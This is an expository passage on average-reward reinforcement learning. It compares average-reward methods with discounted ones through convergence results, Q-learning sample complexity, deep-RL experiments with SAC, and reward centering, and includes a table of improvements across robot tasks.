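Average-reward algorithms are harder to analyse than discounted ones. Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* that the average-reward update isn't a contraction under any measure of distance, so the usual proof that errors shrink at every step fails. The relative values also aren't unique, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the equation true.

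Recent work has reduced this disadvantage. Mustafin and colleagues proved that if there is a single best policy and it settles into one routine from every starting state, value iteration converges geometrically under both objectives. The remaining differences between states' errors eventually shrink at least as fast as a constant proportion per sweep, even at γ = 1. Tian and colleagues developed a method for evaluating a given policy from experience that needs data in proportion to the square of the problem's difficulty, while most earlier guarantees depended on the fourth power. If difficulty rises tenfold, the method needs 100 times as much data instead of 10,000 times. Difficulty rises when the agent moves slowly between states or describes them in nearly identical terms. Discounted learning also scales with the square of difficulty, though the two fields measure difficulty differently.

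Finding the best policy takes more data than evaluating a given one. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (Jiao, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple version of Q-learning with access to a simulator that can sample any action in any state. Halving the error in its estimate of the best average reward takes about 8 times as many samples, down from 32 in an earlier analysis. Halving the gap between the learned policy's average reward and the best possible takes about 32 times as many, down from 256. A more complicated method from 2025 needs only about 4 times as many. The simple version still uses a discount factor, which it adjusts as it learns, but only as a means of maximizing average reward.

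These guarantees cover small problems or simple formulas for value, but average-reward methods also work with neural networks. Adamczyk and colleagues adapted SAC to average reward and tested it on six simulated robots, with 20 runs for each. Their version learned faster and reached higher scores than three earlier average-reward methods, some of which made little progress with the more complex robots. Discounted SAC did poorly on the swimming robot at the usual γ of 0.99 but solved the task with a carefully tuned γ, so the main advantage of average reward there was not having to tune γ.

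Raising γ is often a poor substitute for average reward. When Wan and colleagues increased it from 0.99 to 0.999, scores on the humanoid running task fell by 42% to 75%, depending on the algorithm. Two algorithms improved greatly on the swimming task, but most results across the 15 robot tasks got worse. Adding 100 to every reward hurt performance even more, although it doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends. With that change, three of the four algorithms did worse than random actions on the humanoid task.

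Both changes increase the part of the value that all states share, r̄/(1−γ), which causes the problem that Schneckenreither described. Wan and colleagues tested a similar solution, reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward but keeps the discount. The table shows the mean improvement in reward per step. The last column, calculated from their results, leaves out the swimming robot, which accounts for nearly all of SAC's gain.

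| Algorithm | All 15 robot tasks | Without the swimming robot |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 28% |
| TD3 | 22% | 17% |
| SAC | 158% | 7% |
| PPO | 9% | 7% |

Centering also improved DQN's results on six Atari games by 11% on average. It made the algorithms insensitive to a constant added to every reward. Performance still declined as γ approached 1, though much less sharply than without centering, so designers using it still have to tune the discount.
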